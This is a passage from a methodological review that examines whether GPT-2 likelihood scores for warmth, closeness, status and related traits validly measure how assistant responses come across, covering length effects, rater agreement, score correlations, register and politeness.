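The main text of the paper gives only the average agreement, which is 31.2% for the warmth score and 77.9% for GPT-4o, where tossing a coin would give 50%. The comparison with short neutral responses accounts for about 93% of the gap between the two. When both responses are of similar length, the gap is 6.5 percentage points, which is small enough to be chance in a sample of 300 pairs.

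Shi and colleagues also gave the model judges a prompt describing each level of empathy. They had chosen it from five candidates because its ratings agreed best with human ratings on another dataset. The warmth score, by contrast, was used without adjustment to measure empathy, a trait it was not designed for.

### Ties and the level of chance

Shi and colleagues counted near-ties as disagreements for the empathetic and non-empathetic pairs. They don't define a near-tie or say whether it refers to the human ratings or the automatic scores, and the two would have different effects.

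Ties in the human ratings would lower every measure's agreement with people, because no measure can agree with them on a tied pair. Ties are probably common, since a median of three to five ratings on a five-point scale can take only a few values. If 20% of the pairs were tied, a coin toss would score 40%, and the warmth score's 50.7% would mean that it ordered 63% of the remaining pairs correctly. If there were no ties, 50.7% would be no better than a coin toss.

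On verifiable questions, 66% agreement is better than chance under either assumption. On everyday questions, 43% could be slightly above or below chance. The result for pairs of similar length is therefore weak, but there is no good reason to call it below chance.

Ties in the automatic scores would mainly hurt the model judges, because they rate in whole numbers from 1 to 5 and often give two similar responses the same rating. The warmth score is a decimal and almost never ties. The judges' real advantage on these pairs may therefore be larger than 6.5 points.

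Ties in the human ratings or the warmth score cannot explain why the score agreed with the human order in only 11.7% of pairs with a short neutral response, far below chance. Gemini agreed with the human order in 99.7% of these pairs, so hardly any can have been tied in the human ratings. The warmth score's values lie close together, so a broad definition of a near-tie could lower its agreement. But that should have lowered agreement at least as much on the other pairs, where the responses are more alike. In most of the pairs with a short neutral response, the score must therefore have ranked that response as warmer.

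### Why short replies score so high

The most likely cause is length. The empathetic answer about the forks is 49 words long, and the short neutral one is 15. Since the score is probably an average per token, the constant from the speaker phrases' probabilities has a larger effect in a short text.

Shi and colleagues also scored eight handwritten replies:

| Reply | Warmth score |
|---|---|
| OK. | 0.153 |
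| Good. | 0.113 |
| Thank you. | 0.157 |
| Very Good. | 0.099 |
| Just OK. | 0.187 |
| That sounds really tough. | 0.124 |
| The same, with an apology that the user is going through this | 0.122 |
| The same, with an apology and an offer to listen | 0.091 |

The most sympathetic reply has the lowest score, and "Just OK." has the highest. Shi and colleagues conclude that the score has limited sensitivity to empathetic wording and may depend more on length. Length can't be the whole explanation, because "Just OK." and "Very Good." are about equally long but differ in score by almost as much as any two replies in the table.

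A rough calculation suggests that the probabilities contain evidence of sympathy and that averaging hides it. If the scores are averages, multiplying each by its approximate number of tokens, including three for the speaker phrase, gives the total log ratio. The totals for the three sympathetic replies are about 1.0, 2.2 and 2.6 nats, so they rise with each sympathetic addition while the average falls. The totals for the five neutral replies are between 0.6 and 1.1. Ranking by total would therefore put the two longest sympathetic replies above all the neutral ones. However, a long text can also build up a high total from many slight differences unrelated to sympathy.

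An estimate of 0.8 nats for the constant fits the same data. It would give an otherwise neutral text a score of 0.16 at two tokens and about 0.01 at 70. The five neutral replies average 0.14, and the full-length responses of the models that Shi and colleagues tested average about 0.01. With that constant, a neutral 20-token reply would score 0.035. To match that score, a 60-token response would need an extra 1.4 nats of evidence from its wording, so it would have to be four times as probable after the warm phrases as after the cold ones. Many mildly sympathetic responses would presumably score lower.

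This explains the direction of the error, but without the scores of individual pairs it is hard to know whether it explains an error rate as high as 88%. Shi and colleagues have published their data and code, so somebody could rescore the 300 pairs without the phrases' own probabilities. If agreement rose well above 50%, the constant would be the main cause. If agreement stayed low, the cause would be how GPT-2's probabilities relate to sympathy, or that the rest of the response dilutes the sympathetic wording.

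An assistant that started replying "OK." instead of offering sympathy could therefore get a higher warmth score, although the 300-character cut avoids this problem when both responses are longer than that.

### Warmth and empathy

Shi and colleagues asked people about empathy, not warmth, and a score could measure one well but not the other. *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (2026) gives some idea of how closely the two are related. The study varied how warm and how competent a language model seemed, and asked users to rate it on several traits. Going from the least warm version to the warmest raised ratings of warmth by 2.83 points, affective empathy (responding to another person's feelings) by 1.68, and cognitive empathy (understanding the person's point of view) by 1.33.

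Empathy ratings thus moved in the same direction as warmth ratings, but only about half as far. A cheerful greeting to somebody who has not mentioned any feelings can also be warm without being empathetic. The difference between the traits could explain some of the disagreement when two responses are close in empathy, but it can't plausibly explain why the short neutral replies scored higher. The reply about the forks suggests using chopsticks or a spoon, or buying disposable utensils. Few people would find this warmer than a reply that expresses sympathy and then gives similar advice.

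The same study found that competence affects perceived warmth. Users rated the most competent version 0.86 points warmer than the least competent one. A reader could find one of two responses with equally friendly wording warmer because only that one solves the problem. A likelihood score could reflect this difference only if competent answers also resembled the speech of friends and mentors.

Shi and colleagues may have made the test harder for the warmth score by deliberately weakening stock apologies and reassurance in their pairs. They did this so that the responses would differ in how they acknowledged the user's feelings and not just in a few obvious phrases. Those phrases probably account for much of the difference between the probabilities GPT-2 assigns for a friend and for a dictator. People could also find the differences slight. For example, the non-empathetic answer about the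 forks begins "These things happen to everyone", which some readers would find comforting.

Ordinary warmth training often adds stock phrases, so the score may track that training better than it tracked these pairs. But a score that depends mainly on such phrases is vulnerable to the coaching problem.

### Explaining the conflict

The two studies' results are more consistent than their headline figures suggest. Among the random texts in Cheng and colleagues' sample, the warmth score would rank a warm text above a cold one at least 74% of the time. Among Shi and colleagues' pairs of similar length, it matched human judgments between 51% and perhaps 63% of the time, depending on how ties are counted. If topic contributed to the first result, a drop like this would be expected, because both answers in each of Shi and colleagues' pairs have the same topic.

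Topic may not be responsible for the drop, because the responses in Shi and colleagues' pairs were also closer in manner than a greeting and a computer program, and small differences are harder to detect. Every measure agreed better with raters on verifiable questions than on everyday ones, which suggests that the difficulty of the pairs matters a lot. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need warmth ratings for pairs of responses to the same question, with differences in manner ranging from slight to large. If the score did well when those differences were large, topic would not be essential to its success.

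The evidence so far supports using the warmth score to compare the average warmth of large, varied sets of text. There is little evidence that the higher-scoring of two answers to the same question is the warmer one, and when one answer is much shorter than the other, the score may well rank them in the wrong order.

### Disagreement between people

Part of the shortfall must come from the human ratings. Shi and colleagues found that people use very different standards when they rate empathy, but tend to agree about which of two responses is more empathetic. Their design could not make full use of this agreement because they never showed one person two responses to the same question, to stop raters from comparing them directly. Different people therefore rated the two responses in each pair, and the order can reverse if a lenient group happens to rate the non-empathetic response.

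For example, suppose that two responses truly differ by half a point and that individual ratings typically stray from the true value by one point. Medians of about four ratings would then put the responses in the correct order only a little over 70% of the time, and even a perfect measure of empathy would agree with the human order no more often than that. Such noise may be why none of the seven automatic measures agreed with people on more than 61% of the similar-length pairs.

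W&C-Sent, the dataset of social perceptions by Ayesh and colleagues, gives firmer figures for how consistently people judge traits like these. Between four and seven people rated each item on a seven-level scale. Ayesh and colleagues also tested how well several language models could predict the average ratings. GPT-4o, working without examples, was among the best of them:

| | Trust | Sociability | Competence |
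|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between two halves of the raters | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4o, exact level out of seven | 43% | 44% | 34% |
| GPT-4o, within one level | 91% | 92% | 80% |
| GPT-4o, choosing low, neutral or high | 86% | 80% | 63% |

Individual raters often disagreed. They all chose the same level in only 3% of cases, and all agreed on low, neutral or high in about 27%. Their averages are more reliable. A standard formula for scaling up from half-panels gives the full panel an estimated reliability of about 0.86 for trust, 0.81 for sociability and 0.72 for competence. A perfect measure could be expected to correlate with the panel's averages at no more than the square roots of these values, or about 0.93, 0.90 and 0.85.

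The warmth score falls well below these limits. An effect size of 0.9 in Cheng and colleagues' sample corresponds to a correlation of about 0.41 between the score and the raters' labels. If those labels were as reliable as the averages for trust and sociability, correcting for their errors would raise the correlation only to about 0.45. Disagreement among raters can explain why no measure agrees with them almost perfectly, but it probably doesn't explain why this score's correlation is so low.

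GPT-4o's accuracy is much higher when one level of error is allowed, and a score that misses the exact level can still be useful. Most posts in the dataset are negative, so a program that always answered "low" would be right about 58% of the time for trust and 62% for sociability. GPT-4o's 86% and 80% are well above this. BERTweet, a small model that Ayesh and colleagues fine-tuned on part of the dataset, did better than GPT-4o on competence, at 74%. They did not test likelihood scores.

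The larger problem in applying these figures to assistants is that the raters judged the politicians portrayed in the posts, not the writers. When one writer hoped that Hillary Clinton and Barack Obama would be thrown into the ocean, the raters unanimously gave Obama the lowest rating for sociability, although the post shows only the writer's hostility. People might judge an assistant's manner more consistently than portrayals of politicians, because their political loyalties would matter less, or less consistently, because two polite answers from an assistant differ much less than an attack on a politician and a tribute to one.

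## Whether the trait scores can be told apart

Agreement with human raters can't show that the warmth score measures warmth in particular. Warm texts tend to be intimate and chatty too, so a score that tracked only intimacy would still sometimes agree with the raters. If the five scores measure five traits, they should also differ from one another wherever the traits do.

### The published correlations

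Cheng and colleagues scored six collections of text for all five traits and published the correlation between every pair of scores. C4 is ordinary web text. UltraFeedback (UF), LMSys, PRISM and HH-RLHF contain answers from AI assistants. SHP, which they group with the assistant data, contains answers people wrote on Reddit.

| Pair of scores | C4 | SHP | UF | LMSys | PRISM | HH-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
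| Human-likeness and closeness | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Closeness and status | −0.60 | −0.75 | −0.82 | −0.80 | −0.88 | −0.89 |
| Human-likeness and status | −0.46 | −0.71 | −0.72 | −0.72 | −0.82 | −0.87 |
| Warmth and closeness | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| Warmth and human-likeness | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Warmth and status | −0.24 | −0.44 | −0.22 | −0.38 | −0.43 | −0.46 |
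| Femininity and closeness | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Femininity and human-likeness | 0.23 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Femininity and warmth | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Femininity and status | −0.25 | −0.37 | −0.37 | −0.42 | −0.53 | −0.54 |

The closeness and status scores share 36% of their variation (the square of their correlation) in web text and between 56% and 79% in the other five collections. Human-likeness clusters with them. In HH-RLHF, a single combined score would keep about 93% of the variation in closeness, human-likeness and low status.

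In assistant text, low status can hardly be separated from closeness. This is a serious problem for measuring deference, because low status is the only SocioT score that comes near it. In ordinary life, deference and closeness are easy to tell apart. A hotel clerk defers to guests he barely knows, while a sister might just tell you to move your car. But if a developer trains an assistant to defer more and its status score falls, the developer can't tell whether the assistant now sounds more deferential or just more familiar.

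The warmth score is easier to tell apart from the others. It shares between 14% and 38% of its variation with closeness and at most 21% with human-likeness or status, so it is at least partly distinct. The femininity score is about as distinct, with no correlation above 0.56. However, these figures show only that much of the warmth score reflects something other than closeness, which could be warmth, topic or noise.

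Measurement error lowers correlations and so makes scores look more distinct than they are. *An Updated Guideline for Assessing Discriminant Validity* (Rönkkö and Cho, 2022) therefore defines discriminant validity by the correlation that remains after correcting for this error, which should be low enough for people to regard the two measures as measuring different things. For likelihood scores, the relevant error comes from which speaker phrases the researchers happened to choose. Nobody has published how well a second version of each score, with equally good phrases, correlates with the first, but suppose the figure were 0.9. The correlation of −0.89 between closeness and status would then correct to −0.99. If the warmth score were noisier, and its two versions correlated at 0.6, its correlation of 0.58 with closeness would correct to 0.79.

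### Holding closeness fixed

Warmth and human-likeness correlate at 0.45 in HH-RLHF. Both also correlate with closeness, which may be all that connects them. A partial correlation tests this by estimating how two scores vary together among texts with the same value on a third. For human-likeness (H), warmth (W) and closeness (C), the formula is

r(H, W | C) = (r_HW − r_HC × r_WC) / √[(1 − r_HC²)(1 − r_WC²)]

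The product r_HC × r_WC is the correlation that H and W would have if closeness were their only link. In HH-RLHF it is 0.91 × 0.58 ≈ 0.53, which is more than the actual 0.45. The numerator is therefore about −0.08, and dividing by 0.34 gives −0.23. The same calculation for other pairs and collections gives:

| With closeness held fixed | C4 | SHP | UF | LMSys | PRISM | HH-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
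| Human-likeness and warmth | 0.00 | −0.14 | −0.08 | −0.01 | −0.09 | −0.23 |
| Warmth and status | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| Human-likeness and status | −0.16 | −0.26 | −0.19 | −0.15 | −0.20 | −0.32 |

Among responses that GPT-2 scores as equally typical of someone close, the more human-like ones do not score as warmer, and in HH-RLHF they score as slightly colder. For example, "Ugh, Mondays" and "Have a lovely Monday" might both sound like a friend, but the first is arguably more human-like but no warmer. The raw scores match Cheng and colleagues' report that human-like tone goes with warmth, but closeness seems to explain all of that link, as well as the link between warmth and low status.

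The small negative values are less reliable than the disappearance of the positive ones. Because the published figures are rounded, the HH-RLHF value could be anywhere between about −0.19 and −0.28. The warmth and closeness scores also share some phrases, which is a bigger problem because it probably inflates the correlation between them. If that correlation were actually 0.45 instead of 0.58, the partial correlation would be about +0.11.

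### Real association or shared method

High correlations between the scores could arise because the traits themselves are not distinct, or because a score picks up something besides its own trait. Rönkkö and Cho reviewed how organizational researchers use the term "discriminant validity" and found that some use it to ask whether traits are distinct and others to ask whether a measure picks up only its own trait.

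Cheng and colleagues favour the first kind of explanation, that the traits really go together in language. Developers design assistants to be friendly and helpful, so assistants rarely produce cold or antisocial text in which the traits would diverge. For gender and status, they cite linguistics research that links stereotypically feminine language with powerless language, and they argue that assistants reproduce this stereotype.

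Two features of the table support them. The scoring method was the same for every collection, yet the correlation between closeness and status was −0.60 in web text and −0.89 in HH-RLHF, so the texts must affect the correlation. The status score also compares "He commanded" with "He asked" instead of using the "said" frame, yet it still has one of the strongest correlations with closeness.

*Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* reports a similar pattern from an experiment in which 58 people talked to a chatbot whose instructions varied its warmth and competence. Going from the least to the most warmth raised ratings of human-likeness by 1.31 points on a seven-point scale and ratings of closeness by 0.76. People answered all the questions about the same conversations, so a general liking for the chatbot could have raised every rating. But greater competence,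 which they clearly noticed, did not significantly raise ratings of human-likeness.

The second explanation is shared method variance, meaning that the scores correlate because of how researchers compute them. All five scores use GPT-2's probabilities for the same 300 characters, and all probably average them per token. That averaging makes scores depend on length, so short texts probably score as more human-like, closer and lower in status, which is the pattern in the table. Femininity doesn't fit this explanation. Recomputing the correlations with only the responses that reach the 300-character cut would show how much length contributes.

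The warmth and closeness scores also overlap in the phrases they use. "The stranger said" is the whole low end of the closeness score and a quarter of the low end of the warmth score, and both scores have a friend at the high end. Suppose that each score averages over its phrases, and that GPT-2's probabilities after each phrase vary only randomly, by equal amounts and independently of the other phrases. The two scores would still correlate at about 0.33 because they share "The stranger said", and at about 0.38 if "My friend said" and "The friend said" also behaved identically. The actual correlation in UltraFeedback is 0.37. Real variation is neither equal nor independent across phrases, so this is only an illustration, but it suggests that warmth and closeness may have less in common than their correlations imply. A developer could remove the overlap by using different phrases for the two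 scores.

Method effects are common elsewhere in AI evaluation. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks to see which benchmarks ranked the models similarly. In an analysis of reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, a shared scoring format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as a shared concept did (coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138). Racial-bias and gender-bias tests from the same benchmark also agreed more closely than gender-bias tests from different benchmarks. These correlations are across models rather than texts, but they are a good reason not to assume that method effects are small.

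### The missing competence score

The SocioT family has no score for competence, the other main dimension in the stereotype content model, because Cheng and colleagues could not separate it from topic. For example, an explanation of quantum mechanics sounds like something a competent person would say even when it is wrong. They measured status instead, citing a meta-analysis in which status and competence correlated at 0.9 on average.

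That figure comes from research on how people see social groups, and the status score doesn't behave like competence in assistant text. In the chatbot experiment, users felt 0.41 points closer to the most competent version than to the least competent one, and found the two about equally human-like. The status score, however, falls steeply as both closeness and human-likeness rise. A developer therefore shouldn't read a drop in status as a drop in perceived competence. Omitting competence also makes discriminant evidence for warmth harder to get, because the theory distinguishes warmth most clearly from competence.

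### The empty cells

Campbell and Fiske call a table of several traits measured by one method a fragment, and they warn that fragments hide method effects. In one of their examples, a study of attitudes to authority, people's attitudes to their father and their boss correlated at 0.64 in interviews. On its own, that would have looked like evidence of a general attitude to authority. On a checklist, the same two attitudes correlated at 0.23. The interview and checklist measures of attitude to the boss correlated at −0.10.

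The published SocioT matrices are fragments of this kind. A full design would add human ratings of the same texts, and perhaps ratings by model judges. Most of the comparisons it requires are missing:

| Comparison | Example | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Different traits, both by likelihood score | Warmth score and closeness score | Correlations for six collections |
| Same trait, by score and by people | Warmth score and human ratings of warmth | Yes-or-no labels for all five traits, but no correlations with graded ratings |
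| Different traits, both by people | Human ratings of closeness and of deference | None for texts that also have scores |
| Different traits, by score and by people | Closeness score and human ratings of deference | None |

Cheng and colleagues seem to have had their raters label a separate set of 120 texts for each trait, but one sentence in the paper could mean that the raters labelled every text for all five traits. If so, the data for the last two rows already exist, and somebody only has to compute the correlations. Ibrahim and colleagues tracked their training with the warmth score alone, so that part of their study can't fill these rows.

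The evidence is partial, but it allows a rough version of Campbell and Fiske's test of whether a score agrees better with people's judgments of its own trait than with likelihood scores for other traits. The smallest effect size in the original validation, probably for status, was 0.78. This corresponds to a correlation of about 0.36 between the status score and people's labels, or about 0.46 after correcting for the detail lost in yes-or-no labels. The correlation between the status and closeness scores is at least 0.75 in absolute value in every collection except C4. The status score therefore seems to correlate much more strongly with the closeness score than with people's judgments of status.

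The paper gives no separate effect size for warmth, but a p value below 0.001 with 60 texts implies an effect size of at least about 0.9. That corresponds to a correlation with people's labels of at least 0.41, or about 0.51 after the allowance. The correlation with the closeness score is similar, at 0.37 to 0.62. The comparisons for warmth and status are both crude, since the labels came from different texts and contain errors, but the gap for status is too large for those errors to explain easily.

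To decide between the two explanations, researchers could ask people to rate the same assistant responses for closeness and deference. If the ratings correlated at around 0.85, the traits would go together in assistant text. If they correlated at 0.3, most of the overlap between the scores would come from the method. A rater's impression of one trait can also affect their rating of the other, so the last row of the table is also needed. If the closeness score predicted rated deference as well as the status score did, the status score would add nothing.

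Large samples of ordinary assistant answers can't separate traits that nearly always occur together in those answers. It would help to include texts that assistants seldom write, such as a bossy note from a spouse and a humble letter from a stranger.

Researchers have built such designs for other traits. *EviDial* (2026) measures nine symptoms of depression with five methods. Correlations averaged 0.74 for the same symptom across methods and 0.31 for different symptoms within a method. Campbell and Fiske's test requires the first average to be higher, but according to the paper, these averages don't establish validity by themselves. For the likelihood scores in HH-RLHF, the average absolute correlation between different traits is 0.62, and nobody has measured the correlation for the same trait across methods. Collecting enough ratings is also feasible, since both people and language models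 rated 2,500 responses for *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026).

### What the scores predict

A score can also gain support by predicting things its trait should affect. In the largest such study, which covered more than 400,000 examples in five datasets, Cheng and colleagues found that the responses people preferred had lower average HumT than those they rejected. The raters' race, gender, age and familiarity with language models made no significant difference. In LMSys, preferred responses scored lower in all ten topics, although the difference for mathematics was not significant.

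Greetings in PRISM were the exception. Preferred greetings scored about 3% higher on HumT, by the paper's own conversion, but this difference was not statistically significant either, so the data don't firmly establish that people want more human-like greetings.

These results do little to validate HumT, because no outcome would have counted against it. Many developers assume that people like human-like assistants. Higher scores for preferred responses would have confirmed that assumption. Preferred responses scored lower, and the natural conclusion was that the assumption, rather than the score, was wrong.

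The correlations between the scores also make it hard to say what people dislike. In PRISM, preferred responses were about 4% lower on human-likeness, 6% lower on closeness and 5% higher on status, but only 1% lower on warmth. People could prefer answers that are less human-like, less familiar or more authoritative. They could also prefer answers that get to the point, since friendly openings take up space. When Cheng and colleagues compared their lower-HumT model with the original, people preferred the new model's answers 40% of the time and the original's 36%, which is not a significant difference.

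Comparing human and machine writing is a better test because the score could have failed it. In both datasets that allowed the comparison, human-written answers had higher HumT scores than machine-written answers to the same prompts. But assistant answers scored higher than C4, which is also largely human writing. HumT therefore seems to measure how conversational a text is more than how likely a human is to have written it. That fits its description as a measure of tone, but readers may expect something else from the name.

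The findings on persuasion are harder to interpret. Cheng and colleagues scored responses from a study in which a language model tried to talk people out of conspiracy theories. Responses to people whose belief fell by more than 10 points scored slightly lower on closeness, femininity and warmth, and slightly higher on status, than responses to people whose belief grew stronger. HumT did not differ significantly, making this one of the few comparisons in which HumT and closeness gave different results. In a second dataset, human-written arguments scored higher than machine-written ones on human-likeness, closeness and warmth, and were more persuasive on average.

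Higher warmth scores went with less persuasion in one dataset and more in the other. Perhaps warmth persuades only when it comes from a person, or perhaps the human arguments were better for unrelated reasons, as Cheng and colleagues suggest. In the conspiracy study, warmth may not have caused the weaker persuasion, because somebody who explains a belief through a painful personal story may get a gentler reply and also be harder to convince. Given these possible explanations, neither result is strong evidence about whether the warmth score measures warmth.

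Campbell and Fiske argue that researchers need some confidence in a measure before they use it to test how a trait relates to other things. *Implicit Humanization in Everyday LLM Moral Judgments* (Ayad and Mitra, 2026) shows what can go wrong without it. Ayad and Mitra gave four models 690 simulated requests in which somebody describes a quarrel and asks who was in the wrong, then scored the replies for human-likeness, closeness and warmth. All the averages were above zero, which they took as evidence that every model had a human-like style. But zero is not a neutral point on these scales, so positive averages alone can't support that conclusion.

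The ranking of the models is more informative. GPT-4.1 Mini had the highest average on all three scores and Gemini 2.5 Flash the lowest. This agreement is weaker evidence than three independent results would be, because human-likeness and closeness are nearly the same score in assistant text. The order also reversed for first-person pronouns, which Ayad and Mitra found in 84% of Gemini's replies and 12% of GPT-4.1 Mini's. That is surprising, because the original study found "I" among the words most closely associated with high HumT.

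They suggest that GPT-4.1 Mini sounds friendly by talking about the user ("your feelings are completely valid") without mentioning itself. The two measures may also cover different parts of the reply. If they kept the usual 300-character cutoff, the scores reflect only the opening of the reply, whereas a pronoun could appear anywhere in it. Counting pronouns in the openings alone would show which explanation is right.

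Ayad and Mitra also acknowledge that the method assumes a human style is friendly, intimate and warm, which overlooks people who are rude or cold. Rude human writing would make a good test of the scores, because an insult from a stranger is human-like but neither close nor warm. If HumT stayed high for such texts while the closeness and warmth scores fell, the scores could tell apart traits that usually occur together in assistants' writing.

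## Informal style, politeness and topic as rival explanations

An assistant's warmth score could rise because its responses have become more casual or mention family and friends more often, even if they are no kinder. These changes often accompany real warmth, so a correlation between the score and real warmth can't by itself rule them out as the cause.

### Speech, writing and what friends say

Cheng and colleagues cite two theories of register to explain HumT, and both also apply to the warmth score. In *Language of Immediacy*, first published in German in 1985, Koch and Oesterreicher (2012) distinguish a text's medium, which is either sound or writing, from its manner, which ranges by degrees from "spoken" to "written". The two don't have to match. A lecture is delivered aloud but written in manner, and a printed interview is the reverse. Their list of typical cases runs from an intimate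 conversation and a telephone call with a friend, through a private letter near the middle, to an administrative regulation.

Koch and Oesterreicher call the spoken end the language of immediacy and the written end the language of distance. A text's place between them depends on how well the speakers know each other, whether they can interrupt, how public the exchange is and how much planning it allows. Emotional involvement also matters, whether or not it is kind. Koch and Oesterreicher warn against reading "distance" as derogatory, and they count swear words as part of the rich vocabulary of immediacy. So two brothers shouting at each other are using the language of immediacy, while a considerate letter from a hospital is written in the language of distance. Another of their essays, *Schriftlichkeit und kommunikative Distanz*, equates the language of immediacy with informal language and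 the language of distance with formal language.

The linguist Douglas Biber found a similar contrast by counting grammatical features in collections of English speech and writing. His program first counted 41 features and later 67, as Biber (2014) recalls in *Multi-Dimensional analysis*. He then used factor analysis, a statistical method, to group the features that tend to occur together. In nearly all studies of this kind, in languages as different as Korean and Somali, the first group contrasts an "oral" style, full of pronouns, verbs and adverbs, with a "literate" style, full of nouns and their modifiers. *Dimensions of English*, a summary of Biber's results from the University of Bamberg, adds contractions and questions to the oral features. The contrast also appears within speech alone and within writing alone, so it isn't simply a difference between speech and writing.

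GPT-2 learned what follows "The friend said" from web pages where people report what friends told them. Friends gossip, complain and break bad news as well as offer comfort, nearly always in casual speech. Examiners and dictators appear in print mostly when they make official statements, so a contraction is evidence that the friend is speaking, even if the sentence is unkind.

Casual features are also much more frequent than kind words. In a hypothetical response, 20 casual tokens that each add 0.1 nats to the log ratio would together contribute twice as much as one expression of sympathy that adds 1 nat.

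The other warmth phrases should weaken this effect, since mentors can be formal and a stranger in a story might well be informal ("Got a light?"). The vocabulary of high-scoring texts gives some evidence of how much of the effect remains.

### The vocabulary of high-scoring texts

Cheng and colleagues analysed their texts with LIWC-22, a program that counts words in categories such as pronouns or positive tone. For each score, they compared the highest-scoring quarter of texts with the lowest-scoring quarter. These are the categories that differed most, in assistant responses or in web text:

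| Score | More common in high-scoring texts | More common in low-scoring texts |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth | "You" and other pronouns, positive tone, "allure" | Articles, long words, long sentences, analytic language, politics, power |
| Social closeness | "You", "I" and other pronouns, social words, warmth words, "allure" | Articles, long words, long sentences, commas, analytic language |
| HumT | "I" and other pronouns, verbs, function words, warmth words | Long words, long sentences, numbers, analytic language |
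| Status | Articles, commas, long sentences, analytic language, religion | "I" and other pronouns, verbs, thinking words, warmth words, question marks |

("Allure" covers words that are common in advertising and persuasion, such as "like" and "have". The table leaves out word count and a few minor categories.)

Much of the warmth row matches Biber's contrast between oral and literate style. Even "analytic language" mostly measures grammar, because LIWC raises the score for articles and prepositions and lowers it for pronouns and auxiliary verbs. By these criteria, "You won't like it there" has the profile of a warm text because it has pronouns, short words and no articles, while "The charity offers bereaved families free accommodation near the hospital" has the profile of a cold one.

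Positive tone is among the top categories for warmth and for no other score, which is the best evidence in the table that the warmth score measures more than register. However, the category that Cheng and colleagues describe as markers of warmth is near the top for HumT, closeness and low status but missing from the warmth row. It may have ranked just below the cut, since they list only the top five categories in each kind of text. Even so, if warmth words are near the top for three other scores, one would expect them to be near the top for a warmth score too.

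The quarters also mix responses to very different prompts. "You" may be common in high-scoring texts because many of them give advice to the person asking, rather than answer questions about topics such as history. Repeating the analysis on pairs of responses to the same prompt would remove that explanation.

### Politics is cold and boyfriends are warm

The political words in the warmth row look like an effect of topic. A text about government resembles what dictators say more than what mentors say, whatever its attitude to the reader. This could explain the low warmth scores of "This election used FPTP" and a sentence beginning "It is up to the citizens of the United States". The other scores have similar oddities, such as "David has 2 brothers" scoring as socially close and a sentence giving the date of the Korean War scoring as masculine.

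These examples don't separate topic from register. The high-scoring question about a friend's boyfriend is conversational in grammar as well as personal in subject, and the sentence about the election is impersonal as well as political. A better test would score a chatty remark about politics ("I voted, did you?") and an impersonal one about relationships ("The participant's boyfriend attended the interview"). If the political remark scored higher, register would matter more than topic, at least for such short texts.

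Cheng and colleagues found that average HumT depends on topic, with responses about life advice and creative writing scoring higher than responses about technology or coding. A developer therefore can't compare the HumT scores of two assistants that received different questions. Giving both the same prompts solves that problem, and Cheng and colleagues also used the same prompts when they compared preferred and rejected responses.

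Even when given the same prompts, assistants can mention different topics. When a user asks about a tax deadline, a warmth-trained assistant might add that the user can enjoy the weekend with their family. The word "family" could raise the score whether the user finds the remark kind or presumptuous. A developer could check for this by deleting such remarks and rescoring the responses, but this would also remove some real warmth.

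### Warmth, formality, politeness and deference

Invented sentences show how these four traits can come apart:

| Sentence | Warm | Formal | Polite | Deferential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Please accept my deepest sympathy on the death of your father. | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Nobody wants you here, dude, so get lost. | No | No | No | No |
| I do beg your pardon, madam, but I'm afraid I could not possibly agree. | Hardly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
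| Sit down, love, and eat something. | Yes | No | Not especially | No |

A warmth score that depended mainly on informality would wrongly rank a casual insult above a formal condolence, and one that depended mainly on politeness would wrongly rank a polite refusal above a blunt invitation to eat. A few hundred sentences like these would therefore make a useful test set.

Readers may not see the traits as this separate. *Characterizing Similarities and Divergences in Conversational Tones in Humans and LLMs* (Huang, van Rijn and colleagues, 2024) introduces a procedure that could test this. One participant named the tone of a sentence, the next wrote a new sentence in that tone, and so on for many rounds. The study took 40 tones and 80 sentences from these rounds and from the same exercise with GPT-4. Another 275 people then gave 16,000 ratings of how well the tones fitted the sentences. Two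 tones are similar if their ratings rise and fall together across the sentences. Applying the procedure to "warm", "formal", "polite" and "deferential" would show how strongly people associate these traits in ordinary language.

Politeness comes in two forms, which may shift a warmth score in opposite directions. The standard account, Brown and Levinson (1987), distinguishes positive politeness, which affirms the listener through compliments or interest ("I love how you ended it"), from negative politeness, which avoids imposing through hedging or indirectness ("I wonder whether the ending might benefit from another look"). Brown and Levinson class deference as negative politeness, while a later computational study by Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues (2013) classes it as positive.

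Assistants seem to favour negative politeness. Zhao and Hawkins (2025), in *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production*, found that models rely on it too heavily even when the context calls for building rapport. Zhao (2026), a thesis with the same title, describes 208 scenarios in which somebody asks for an opinion on their work, such as a poem or a presentation. Each scenario specifies how good the person replying thinks the work is and, in most cases, whether they want to be informative, make the other person feel good, or both. People wrote 624 replies, and GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B together wrote another 624.

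When the work was good, people cut back on hedging and other negative politeness strategies, but the models kept using them. The models also used more formal words, tending to write "fabulous" or "excellent" where people wrote "awesome" or "great". Newer assistants may behave differently, but if an assistant hedges this much before warmth training, the training could raise its score just by removing the hedges. "Your analysis seems reasonably sound" might become "Your analysis is sound", which some readers would find warmer and others only more confident.

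Training an assistant to be more deferential could have the opposite effect, since the added hedging may resemble what a stranger says. But apologies also count as negative politeness, and friends apologise, so it is hard to predict how each strategy affects the warmth score. Zhao has published all 1,248 replies, so another researcher could score them and find out. They would need to treat the strategy labels with some caution, because GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet annotated the replies and chose exactly the same set of strategies only 39.8% of the time. The original researchers corrected the labels by hand because of this disagreement.

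The same study casts some doubt on the idea that formal wording puts people off. Human evaluators preferred the models' replies to the human ones in 66% of comparisons, and also preferred them when the speaker's only goal was to make the person feel good. If people heard formal, hedged language as cold, they would probably have preferred the human replies at least for that goal. But preference is different from perceived warmth, and the models' replies may have been better written.

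### Measuring formality separately

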